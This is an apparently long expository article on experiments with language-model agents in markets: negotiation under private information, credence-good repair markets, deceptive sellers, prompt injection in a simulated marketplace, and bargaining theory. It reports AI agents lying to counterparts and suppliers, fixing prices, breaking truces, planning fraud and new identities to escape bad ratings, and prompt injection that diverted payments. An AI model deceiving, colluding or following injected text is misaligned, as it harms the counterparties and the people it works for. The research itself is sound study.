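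In the grocery game, neither side could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which may partly explain why knowledge was worth so little. But preliminary runs in which the two sides took turns gave similar results.

How much the informed party gains also depends on the model. In Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a buyer who knew whether demand would be high or low negotiated a supply contract with a seller who didn't. When both sides used the same model, the buyer kept an average of 40 percent of the joint profit with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. An agent therefore can't assume that a better-informed counterpart will fail to use its advantage.

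Misleading claims can also prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. In a negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues reproduce, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.40 and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a limit of 26.60. When the buyer offered 25, the seller replied that this was below its cost, although it had noted a profit of 2.60 in its private reasoning. The buyer concluded that the cost was probably above 25 and made a final offer of 26. The seller refused that too, and both got nothing.

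### Training a model for profit

Training a model by rewarding it for the profit it makes in negotiations can greatly improve weak bargaining. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a mid-sized model trained this way won more than twice the share of the available gains captured by far larger general-purpose models, including a version of GPT-5.4.

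*Used Car Salesbots?* also measured how such training affects honesty. It trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. The training used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earned a high reward. The reward was the model's share of the gains from trade, or zero if there was no deal, so lying was not rewarded directly.

In one setting, the researchers trained a seller that knew both sides' price limits to bargain with an untrained buyer that knew only its own. When they trained the seller with GRPO, the average price rose by 35 percent of the gains from trade, and the seller's honesty score fell by 0.44. With CISPO, the price rose by 47 percent of the gains, honesty fell by 0.72, and the average price ended up slightly above the buyer's own limit. If the seller would take $1.50 and the buyer would pay $2.50, that price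 would be about $2.53. The buyer's average share of the gains fell from 63 percent before the training to -3 percent after it. The more aggressive seller also closed fewer deals, with its deal rate falling by 28 percentage points.

Those losses came from buyers bidding above their own limits, not from a subtle failure to infer what the seller knew. The price was the midpoint between the bid and an asking price no higher than the bid, so a buyer could pay more than its limit only by bidding more than its limit. A simple program that blocked such bids would have prevented all of these losses.

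Stronger models are less likely to make this mistake. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6 percent, and the strongest group in none. But Erdogan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5, running with little reasoning, tried to accept a losing offer in 13 of 180 negotiations where it wasn't given the other side's exact limit. In 11 of the 13, it recommended refusing in its written explanation.

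Training the buyer instead had a similar effect. The price fell by about 45 percent of the gains, and the buyer's honesty score fell by about 0.35. Training one model to play both roles against itself moved prices in the seller's favor, left the gains unevenly split, and led to fewer deals. With CISPO, when only the buyer knew both limits, the two sides together achieved 83 percent of the possible gains, down from 90 percent.

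The lower honesty scores may overstate how much more the models lied after training. In one example, the seller of a bag of salt made nearly the same bland remarks about a fair price before and after training. Before training, its price was $5.50 and its honesty score was 2. Afterward, its price was $7.00, above the buyer's limit of $6.17, and its score was 0. The judge saw the offers as well as the messages, so some of the decline probably reflects harder bargaining rather than less honest messages.

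Training a model for profit may not always make it less honest. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no statistically clear change in behavior after 50 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO, though that may have been too little training to matter. In the same paper, fine-tuning for honesty made the model lie less often. A developer can therefore influence honesty through training, but someone dealing with another company's agent usually cannot know what it learned to pursue.

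### Paying for a service the buyer can't judge

The risk to a buyer is greater when the seller's knowledge affects what the buyer gets. A mechanic knows whether a noise means a loose bolt or a failing gearbox, and the car's owner may not be able to tell which it was, even after paying. Economists call such services *credence goods*. The mechanic can cheat in three ways. *Under-treatment* is doing the small job when the problem is big, so the problem remains. *Over-treatment* is doing the big job when the small one would have been enough. *Over-charging* is doing the small job and billing for the big one.

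In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated this kind of market with GPT-5.1 in every role. Each of four consumers has a small or a big problem, with equal chance, and doesn't know which. Four experts each post prices for a small treatment, which costs them 2 to provide, and a big treatment, which costs them 6. The big treatment solves either problem. A consumer gets 10 if the treatment works and nothing if it doesn't, and pays the expert either way. A consumer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

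In one version, consumers can verify which treatment they received, so the expert can't overcharge. The expert can still choose the wrong treatment, but consumers can tell from its prices which one it has a reason to choose. An expert who charges 3 and 7 makes a profit of 1 on either treatment, so it gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. If it then chooses honestly, the consumer pays 5 on average and comes out 5 ahead. An expert who charges 3 and 6 looks cheaper but profits only from the small treatment, so it has a reason to provide that one every time. The small treatment works half the time, so the consumer comes out only 2 ahead on average. Consumers should therefore prefer the expert who charges more for the big treatment, and competition should lead every expert to charge 3 and 7.

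The GPT-5.1 consumers did not reason this way. The table shows what happened when each market ran only once, with different goals in the experts' instructions. The expected results assume that experts follow their financial incentives and are honest when they have nothing to gain by cheating.

| Experts' goal | Average prices, small and big | Profit on each treatment | Consumer's expected result | Consumers who entered |
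|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own payoff | 5 and 9 | 3 and 3 | gains 3 | none |
| None stated | 4 and 7 | 2 and 1 | gains 1 | all |
| Fairness | 6 and 8 | 4 and 2 | loses 1 | none |
| The joint payoff | 2 and 3 | 0 and −3 | gains 3 | all |

Consumers entered when prices were low and stayed out when prices were high, regardless of the markups. Accepting prices of 4 and 7 was a clear mistake, because the experts who charged them had a reason to under-treat and generally intended to. Entering was therefore worth only 1, compared with 1.6 for staying out.

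Refusing 5 and 9 is easier to defend. Equal markups remove a reason to cheat but don't reward honesty. The theory assumes that experts with equal markups treat honestly, but the self-interested GPT-5.1 experts planned to cheat anyway. If they always provided the small treatment, a consumer would only break even.

When consumers couldn't verify which treatment they received, a self-interested expert did best by providing the small one and charging for the big one. A consumer who expected this would pay at most 3.40, since the small treatment was worth 5 on average and staying out was worth 1.60. Most experts charged 7 or 8 for the big treatment, so consumers were right to stay away, and all of them did. The market failed because the experts didn't lower their prices enough to make up for the risk of fraud.

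The exception was experts instructed to maximize the joint payoff. They charged average prices of 2 and 6, almost every consumer entered, and there was very little fraud. But those prices would not have stopped a selfish expert from under-treating, so consumers depended on the experts not being selfish. The experts also lost money on average, which real businesses could not keep doing.

Making experts liable for solving the problem, with whichever treatment it required, brought every consumer into the market, whatever the experts' goal. Liability works because it rules out the worst result for the consumer, paying for a treatment that fails. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) had likewise found no successful trades between AI consumers and AI experts without liability.

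Liability did not stop experts from over-charging. Experts with no stated goal or a selfish one charged 8 for everything, so a consumer gained 2 and the expert made an average of 4. Competition should have brought the price down to 5, leaving the consumer with 5 and the expert with 1. Over-charging only moves money between the two sides, whereas under-treatment loses the value that a successful repair would have created.

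### Coming back to dishonest experts

Erlei and Meub also let the same agents deal with each other for 16 rounds, without liability. Prices fell quickly and most consumers began to enter within a few rounds, but fraud continued. When consumers could neither verify the treatment nor recognize individual experts, those who went to self-interested experts paid about 4 on average and always got the small treatment, even for a big problem. They could expect to gain only about 1 by entering, which was still worse than staying out.

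Low prices sometimes protected consumers. When consumers could verify the treatment, they paid under 3 on average, so even a treatment that works half the time was worth buying. Judging experts by price alone was therefore good enough in that market, but it was costly in the other.

Erlei and Meub compare these results with an experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in which people played almost the same game. The next table shows how often consumers with a big problem got only the small treatment.

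| What consumers could do | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, maximizing the joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither verify treatments nor recognize experts | 73% | 100% | 6% |
| Recognize experts | 64% | 87% | 3% |
| Verify treatments | 53% | 100% | 3% |
| Do both | 36% | 99% | 13% |

Among people, verification and recognition together halved under-treatment, but they made little difference to GPT-5.1, whose behavior depended almost entirely on its instructions. Consumers could punish a dishonest expert they recognized, but they mostly kept choosing experts with low prices. In most versions, an expert who attracted any consumers attracted about three of the four.

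The study's findings on how reputation affects income are less reliable. Customers of self-interested experts earned a total of 55 per market when they could recognize experts and 160 when they couldn't. Recognition appeared to help when experts had no stated goal. But when every expert under-treats, a sale creates a gain of 8 if the problem is small and a loss of 2 if it is big, so incomes depend heavily on which problems come up. The reported figures for self-interested experts imply that about 69 percent of paying customers had small problems when experts were anonymous, compared with about 48 percent when they were recognizable. That difference could account for most of the apparent harm from reputation.

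### Why only some informed parties profited

In the grocery, car and expert-services experiments, the models seem to have given too much weight to the numbers in front of them, such as an opening bid, a first proposed price or a posted fee. Like the trading models that Optiver examined, these models often failed to act on what they knew. The car sellers could list the buyer's priorities, and GPT-5.1 correctly answered every question about the rules of the expert market before playing.

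The consequences differed because the informed side had to do different things to profit. In the grocery and car negotiations, it had to turn its knowledge into better offers over several rounds, and the models were bad at that. An expert doesn't need to bargain well, because once a consumer with a big problem has committed to paying, providing the small treatment saves the expert 4. An agent that buys something it can't inspect can therefore be exploited even by a counterpart that negotiates badly.

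## Language-model agents facing deceptive or stronger counterparts

Buyers in real markets also meet sellers who invent awards and reviews, and sellers who bargain better than they do. Since 2025, several experiments have put language models in markets with both kinds of seller.

Agents can lose money in such markets by believing a false claim, taking the first offer without looking at others, forgetting what they learned last month, or agreeing to a price they know is a loss. These mistakes need different remedies, so it matters which one an experiment has found.

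### False claims in a market with many sellers

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft. In its larger version, 100 agents shop on behalf of customers and 300 represent businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. One customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches a directory, asks businesses about their menus, prices and facilities, receives proposals, then accepts one and pays. At the start, only the businesses know whether they can meet the request and what they would charge.

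An order is worth twice the average price of its items if it meets every requirement and nothing otherwise, and the customer pays either way. Suppose the dish costs 10 dollars everywhere and half the restaurants that serve it lack the required live music. An agent that picks one of them at random gains 10 dollars half the time and loses 10 dollars half the time, so it has to ask questions to gain on average.

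To test deception, Bansal and colleagues put false statements in some businesses' descriptions, such as invented awards and reviews, or alarming rumors about competitors. Other descriptions contained *prompt injection*, text written to look like an instruction to the agent reading it.

None of this had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of it, though the more forceful kind of prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. False awards and reviews also won it extra sales, especially from the two small models.

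In this market, the customer's result depended only on the items, the facilities and the price, so an agent could ignore a false award without suspecting it was false. The experiment therefore shows which models kept to what the customer had asked for. It is weaker evidence about how they would treat a false claim that mattered to the customer, such as a restaurant's claim to have live music when it has none.

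### Taking the first proposal

Models that ignored false claims often failed to compare honest offers. When several businesses sent proposals, the agents chose the first one 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. GPT-4.1 showed the least bias when it hired contractors, choosing the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a 4.5-fold difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted deception, chose the first proposal every time in some versions of the experiment.

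The leading models showed little preference for businesses near the top of a search list, so they can evidently weigh options they see together. But proposals arrive one at a time, and an agent can compare them only if it chooses to wait.

The businesses in the test of list order were identical. If they were also identical in the test of proposal order, the customer lost nothing by taking the first proposal, and the result shows only a habit of taking it. If prices differed, the habit would cost the customer money. Suppose suitable restaurants charge between 8 and 12 dollars, with every price equally likely. The first proposal would cost 10 dollars on average, while the cheapest of three would cost 9.

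The habit could also make first proposals worse over time. If replying fast wins the sale, the sellers with the largest markups gain the most from replying fast, since they earn the most from each sale. The first proposal would then come from a worse-than-average seller, and accepting it without comparing others would expose the customer to adverse selection.

When the first search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' total gains in the larger restaurant market fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 running with minimal reasoning, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads an agent to talk to more unsuitable businesses, which makes early proposals more likely to be bad and hurts agents that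 accept them.

### Strange stories and prices below cost

The leading models' resistance to false claims might depend on having seen similar claims before. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, some of the same researchers (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simpler market with one buyer and one seller. The seller had ten coffee beans, which it valued at 4 dollars each. The buyer valued them at 8 dollars each and had 30 dollars to spend. They had five turns to agree on a price, and any price between 4 and 8 dollars a bean would leave both better off.

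The researchers then used a language model to write about 30,000 bargaining strategies for the buyer, based on 2,500 Wikipedia articles with no obvious connection to coffee. Many give an absurd excuse for a low price, such as an invented law, emergency or technical fault, and a person would probably laugh at most of them.

| Seller | Negotiations in which it sold at a loss |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
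| GPT-5.1 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

Without these strategies, GPT-5.1 bargained with itself 1,000 times and neither side ever made a loss. If the true loss rate had been 0.5 percent, the chance of seeing no losses in 1,000 rounds would have been less than 1 percent, so the strategies almost certainly made a difference. Huang and colleagues found that the models held firm against familiar tactics such as an extreme opening bid or an appeal to authority. They suggest that the strange stories worked because training had not prepared the models for them, and because a helpful model tends to go along with whatever it hears.

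The 0.5 percent rate is an average over the whole pool of strategies, so it understates the risk from a dishonest buyer, who would keep reusing the few that work. The count also leaves out smaller mistakes. A seller that could have got 6 dollars a bean but accepted 4.50 because of a false story is still counted as safe.

As in the grocery experiment, a program that enforced the limit the seller already knew would have prevented every loss in the table. But some of the stories were warnings that the beans would soon be worthless, and a seller unsure of their value might have lowered its limit in response.

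### Sellers who can fake quality

In both Microsoft experiments, the researchers wrote or generated the deception. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) let the sellers decide whether to deceive. Ten GPT-4o sellers traded with ten GPT-4o buyers for ten rounds, and each version of the market ran five times.

A high-quality product costs 4 dollars to make, sells for 8 and is worth 12 to the buyer. A low-quality one costs 2, sells for 3 and is worth 4. The price depends on what the seller claims, and buyers learn the true quality only after paying. A seller that passes off a low-quality product as a high-quality one makes 6 dollars, compared with 4 on a real high-quality product, and the buyer loses 4.

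In one version, the only protection was a public count of good and bad ratings. In the other, sellers could also attach a *warrant* to a claim, a deposit they forfeited if the buyer showed that the claim was false. The deposit was 8 dollars for a claim of high quality, and a challenge cost the buyer 1 dollar.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
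| Fakes sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Fakes as a share of products sold as high-quality | 17% | 4% |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

(The third row follows from the other figures and the profit on each kind of sale.)

The buyers bought everything on offer in every run. Lei and colleagues show that this would be a bad mistake against sellers who maximize profit. Such sellers would fake every product, because they would earn $54 a round from nine fakes but only $16 from four genuine high-quality products. Buyers who expected this would refuse anything advertised as high quality, and only cheap goods would sell, as in Akerlof's market.

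The GPT-4o sellers were told to maximize their profit but were far more honest than that goal called for. With ratings only, each run had about 216 sales of genuine high-quality products and 46 of fakes. Buyers gained $4 on each genuine product and lost $4 on each fake, so a buyer who believed every claim of high quality made an average of $2.60 per purchase. Trust was therefore profitable with these sellers, but it would have lost money if more than half of the claims had been false. Since the buyers accepted everything, the experiment doesn't show that they would have noticed.

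The figures for warrants point to a clearer mistake. If the totals include warrant payments, as the paper's formulas do, they are inconsistent with even one successful challenge. So either every fake came without a warrant, or buyers who received a fake with a warrant failed to claim the 7 dollars they were entitled to. In the first case, the missing warrant should have warned buyers. A warrant costs nothing to a seller whose claim is true, so a seller that omits one is probably making a false claim.

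Before each round, the researchers also asked the sellers about their plans. In the ratings-only market, every seller intended to take advantage of the last rounds, when bad ratings could no longer hurt it. About 63 percent showed interest in returning under a new identity to escape a bad record, and 43 percent showed interest in cheating early, before any ratings appeared.

Cheating varied a good deal with the setting. In other versions, sellers could exchange messages and learned of some financial pressure, such as a price war or heavy debts. With ratings only, these versions had between 7 and 10 fakes per run, far below 45.8, even though the pressure was meant to encourage cheating. In the price war, warrants made little difference to the number of fakes. The study tested only GPT-4o, which is an old model.

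### A year of running a vending machine

Markets that last a few turns or rounds can't show whether an agent stays careful over a long period. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Andon Labs, the testing company that partnered with Anthropic on the project, also runs a simulated version that lasts a year.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. The model searches for wholesalers, orders by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year. Some suppliers try to exploit it with unreasonable prices or bait-and-switch offers, and even honest suppliers bargain for as much as they can get. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds.

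An agent can avoid an inflated price by getting a second quote, without working out whether the supplier is dishonest. A second quote protects much less against a supplier that takes the money and sends something worse than it promised. According to Andon Labs, the best models are good at finding low prices, either by bargaining persistently or by looking for better suppliers.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the following averages from six runs per model. The last column also uses TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

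| Model | Average final balance | Lied to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |

Progress has been fast, since Grok 4.3, which preceded Grok 4.7, finished with only $35. But Andon Labs estimates, according to the research group Epoch AI, that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, about four times the best model's result. Dishonest suppliers can explain only part of that gap, because the score also depends on product choice, restocking and pricing.

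Claude Opus 4.8 showed the clearest failure with dishonest suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as the previous version, Opus 4.7. In one run it spent over $9,000 on a wholesaler's "membership". Opus 4.7 finished the year with an average of $10,937, so the membership could hardly have paid for itself even if the wholesaler had been honest.

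### Models that deceive their suppliers and rivals

The models in these tests also deceive others. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose.

Most of the lies to suppliers are about other suppliers' prices. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had for months charged about a fifth less than the prices it had really paid. In another, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. The competing supplier matched the false price. Claude Fable 5 did something similar, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

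The supplier that matched the price treated the claim as evidence, although any buyer could have made it. The supplier may still have profited, since it presumably knew its own costs, but it gave up as much as 35 cents per can that it might have kept by asking for a recent invoice.

Andon Labs also runs a version in which several models operate machines at the same location. TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined agreements to fix prices and broke 11 truces with its rivals, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one. A rival offered a truce by Opus 5 therefore needs a reason to think it will last before accepting. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, but the competitor would have seen only an offer to sell it stock.

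GPT-6 Astra earned the most without telling any lies, so dishonesty was not necessary for a good result. Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six of the shared-location games, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. An honest model also doesn't have to be gullible. Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessors and easier to cheat, but GPT-6 Astra would have had difficulty reaching its score if it had lost a lot of money to fraud.

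### Facing a better negotiator

A counterpart can have an advantage without lying or holding private information about the goods. A stronger negotiator works out more from the same messages, such as the most the other side would pay and who else might want the item. The effect on the weaker side is much the same as if the counterpart had started with better information.

Anthropic measured this advantage in Project Deal, in which agents made deals for 69 employees. The company ran four markets at the same time with the same people and belongings. In two of them, including the one whose 186 deals counted, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The participants didn't know about this difference until the end.

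Anthropic found that people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Added together, these differences suggest that an Opus seller facing a Haiku buyer would get about $5.13 more than a Haiku seller facing an Opus buyer, roughly a quarter of the average price of $20.05. One participant's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller.

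The sale of a lab-grown ruby shows one way this happened. The Opus agent asked for 60 dollars, and competition among several buyers raised the price to 65. The Haiku agent asked for 40 and let a buyer talk it down to 35. Most of the 30-dollar difference came from the Haiku agent's lower asking price.

Anthropic notes that the agents chose which deals to pursue, so the estimated price effects may be too large if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities. Opus sellers got an average of 24.18 from Haiku buyers and 18.63 from Opus buyers. That difference of 5.55 is more than twice the estimated effect for the same item, probably because the two groups of buyers bought different things.

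The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so participants may have had a slight sense of the difference that the survey couldn't detect.

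People would understandably miss a loss of this kind. Someone who told their agent to accept at least 30 dollars for a bicycle and got 38 can see that the price is above the limit but can't easily tell that a better agent would have got 65, so they have no obvious reason to complain. In this respect negotiation is a credence good, like a car repair.

Telling an agent to bargain hard did not make up for a weaker model. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because their asking prices were higher. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less. Anthropic notes that its results resemble earlier findings on model size in *The Automated but Risky Game*. That paper also describes agents that overspent or accepted unreasonable deals, losses that a principal could at least have noticed afterward.

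### Telling the failures apart

The experiments suggest at least four separate failures that can lead an agent to lose money to a dishonest seller, so a loss does not by itself show that the agent was too trusting.

| Failure | Example | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Not suspecting a false claim | Small models paid more to businesses with invented awards | The loss disappears when the counterpart is honest |
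| Not comparing offers | Leading models took the first proposal | The loss remains when every counterpart is honest |
| Not remembering | Claude Opus 4.8 kept a dozen overlapping sets of notes | The loss shrinks when the agent can see more of its history |
| Not keeping to a limit | GPT-5.1 sold beans for less than they were worth to it | The agent already knew enough to refuse |

Opus 4.8 is hard to classify because it had several of these problems at once. Besides paying frauds, it accepted prices about twice as high as the ones Opus 4.7 negotiated. The higher prices alone could account for much of its poor result. If two agents sell a drink for $2, the one that bought it for $1.40 makes less than half as much per can as the one that bought it for $0.70, even if every supplier is honest.

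Opus 4.8 also had a poor memory. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, and when it reaches the limit, it has to replace its history with a summary. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and had to summarize more than twice as often. It did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that it remembered more at the lower setting because it summarized less. An agent that has lost the record of a bad delivery may pay the same fraud again, and a warning to be more suspicious wouldn't restore the record. The overall results don't show whether this happened, but comparing how much Opus 4.8 paid to frauds at each setting would.

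A later Claude model had the opposite problem. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about Andon Labs' findings, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the test and suspected that its suppliers were fake. It thought a supplier's closure was a trick and mistook customers' complaints for exam questions. It was partly right, since the published description of the test warns of dishonest suppliers and sudden closures. But it bargained weakly, placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and ranked twelfth.

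A small first order is a sensible way to check a new supplier because it limits the loss if the supplier is a fraud. If the goods arrive as promised, the agent can order more, since it now has some evidence that the supplier is honest. An agent that keeps placing small orders repeats the expense of the check without using the result.

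## The cost of refusing good trades

Refusing a good trade also leaves an agent worse off, but the loss doesn't appear in its accounts. A buyer that turns down a 6,000-dollar car worth 7,500 dollars to it forgoes a gain of 1,500 dollars. The consumers who stayed out of the one-shot expert markets avoided dishonest experts, but they also gave up every repair worth paying for. Even perfectly rational parties miss some good trades, so a missed trade isn't always a mistake.

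### Why some good trades always fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no bargaining procedure can complete every worthwhile trade between a buyer and a seller with purely private values, if both are free to stay out and no outsider pays a subsidy. They assumed that each side knows only the range and likelihood of the other's possible values. They also assumed that the two values are independent, that every value in each range is possible, and that the ranges overlap, so either side might value the good more.

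The obstacle is that each side can get a better price by misstating its value. A procedure can remove that temptation by charging the buyer what the good is worth to the seller and paying the seller what it is worth to the buyer. Neither side's claim then affects its own price. But as Ausubel and colleagues explain, each side then receives the whole gain from trade, so together they receive twice what the trade creates. If the good is worth 400 dollars to the seller and 600 to the buyer, the buyer pays 400, the seller receives 600, and somebody else has to supply the missing 200. Entry fees can't cover the shortfall, because the buyers who value the good least and the sellers who value it most expect to gain too little to pay the fees. Any other procedure that completes every worthwhile trade has to leave both sides as well off on average, so it has the same shortfall.

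The theorem doesn't apply when everyone knows that a gain exists. In the grocery experiment, for example, every trade would have gone through at a fixed price of $2.10 for rice. Lecture notes from Ohio State University describe another exception, in which each person already owns half of the good. Whoever reports the higher value buys the other half for a third of that reported value. If all values in the range are equally likely, both do best to report honestly, because neither knows in advance whether they will buy or sell, so exaggerating is as risky as understating.

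### How much the two sides lose

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyzes a procedure in which a buyer and a seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise they don't trade.

Suppose the good is worth s to the seller and b to the buyer, and each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In an equilibrium where both sides' prices rise in a straight line with their values,

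- the seller asks for (2/3)s + 1/4;
- the buyer offers (2/3)b + 1/12.

A seller who raises the asking price by a dollar gets 50 cents more if the trade still happens, but risks losing the trade. These formulas balance the two effects. The buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's only when b − s is at least 1/4.

If the unit is a thousand dollars, a seller who values the item at $400 asks for $517. A buyer who values it at $600 offers only $483, so they don't trade and miss a gain of $200. A buyer who values it at $700 would offer $550, and the two would trade at $533.

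The possible gains from trade average 1/6 over all pairs of values, and the gains from the trades that happen average 9/64 over the same pairs, or 84 percent as much. The table shows how this share would change if trade required a larger or smaller difference between the two values.

| Smallest difference at which they trade | Worthwhile trades completed | Possible gains kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
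| 1/4 | 56% | 84% |
| 1/2 | 25% | 50% |
| 3/4 | 6% | 16% |

With a threshold of 1/4, the two sides miss 44 percent of worthwhile trades but lose only 16 percent of the gains, because the missed trades are the least valuable. Counting refusals would therefore overstate the loss.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other voluntary, unsubsidized procedure does better on average in this case. Allowing talks to reopen after a failed round would therefore not improve the average result, even though the sealed prices can reveal that both sides would gain from a trade. They also showed that a profit-maximizing broker who controls all trade between the two sides would set the threshold at 1/2, and half of the gains would be lost.

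Competition reduces the loss. Ausubel and colleagues cite a result that, with m buyers and m sellers, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/m², so doubling the number on each side cuts it to about a quarter.

### How one refusal leads to another

The missed trades described so far come from haggling, but fear of what the other side knows can also prevent trades at a fixed price. Carroll (2016), in *Informationally Robust Trade and Limits to Contagion*, gives the example of an employer and a job candidate who can't negotiate the salary. The candidate knows more about her own productivity, and the employer knows more about the work.

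A highly skilled candidate may refuse a job because they have better options, so the employer has reason to hesitate over one who accepts. If the employer then rejects more candidates, the ones it still wants are more likely to be those for whom the job is a bad deal. That gives candidates more reason to refuse, which makes the employer more hesitant. The same process destroyed the five-state bet, but that bet created no gains. Carroll asks how much damage this process can do to a deal that usually benefits both sides.

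In Carroll's numerical example, there is an 80 percent chance that the employer and the candidate both gain 1. There is a 10 percent chance that the employer gains 3 and the candidate loses 1, and a 10 percent chance of the reverse. Carroll proves that, whatever each side knows, some equilibrium preserves at least 60 percent of the total gains.

The proof assigns each failed deal to one of two groups, one in which the employer would lose on average and one in which the candidate would. In 10 percent of all cases, the employer loses 1. If its group also includes cases where it gains 1, the average reaches zero once these make up another 10 percent of all cases, so the group must cover less than 20 percent. The same limit applies to the candidate's group, so together they cover less than 40 percent.

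The harm can reach this limit even without private information. Suppose a public report gives the same warning in every case where the candidate would lose and in almost as many where both would gain. The candidate refuses whenever the warning appears, and a similar warning about the employer's losses makes the employer refuse good trades in the same way. A chain of suspicion can't do more harm than these two public warnings, however long it is.

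Carroll's bound on the loss is small when neither side is likely to be hurt by the deal, but the size of the possible harm matters too. In the next table, both sides normally gain 1, and whenever one side loses, the other gains enough to keep the total at 2.

| Chance that a given side loses | Size of its loss | Smallest share of gains preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 60% |
| 5% | 1 | 80% |
| 1% | 1 | 96% |
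| 1% | 10 | 78% |

In the takeover game, at the other extreme, the bound guarantees nothing at a fixed price of 60. The buyer would lose at that price if the firm were worth less than 40 to its owner, and the owner would lose if it were worth more than 60. Each happens 40 percent of the time.

Even where the bound is reassuring, it applies only to the best equilibrium. It is also always an equilibrium for both parties to refuse every deal, because neither gains by accepting if the other refuses. Two habitually suspicious agents could therefore miss nearly all the gains from trade, and neither could fix this alone.

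### One fraud with nine identities

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, tested language models in a market where suspicion was clearly justified. In their Lemon Market, 12 sellers offer used cars to 12 buyers over 50 rounds. A single fraudster controls 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the sellers. It sells only cars in poor condition, advertises them as better, and gives each seller it controls a different writing style. When buyers' votes push one of these sellers' reputations below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the fraudster replaces that seller with a new identity whose reputation starts at 0.8.

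In each round, a buyer sees up to five random listings with their prices, descriptions and seller reputations, and its own recent purchases. It can bid on one car or pass. Gemini 3 Flash played all the sellers. Karten and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 as buyers, with three runs per setting.

A mint car is worth 50,000 dollars, and one in poor condition is worth about 5,000. If both are sold as mint for 42,500, the buyer gains 7,500 on a mint car and loses 37,500 on one in poor condition. As in the earlier marketplace example, the loss is five times the gain, so buying pays only if the chance of fraud is below one in six. Even if the fraudster controls three of the 12 sellers, buying from a random listing is too risky.

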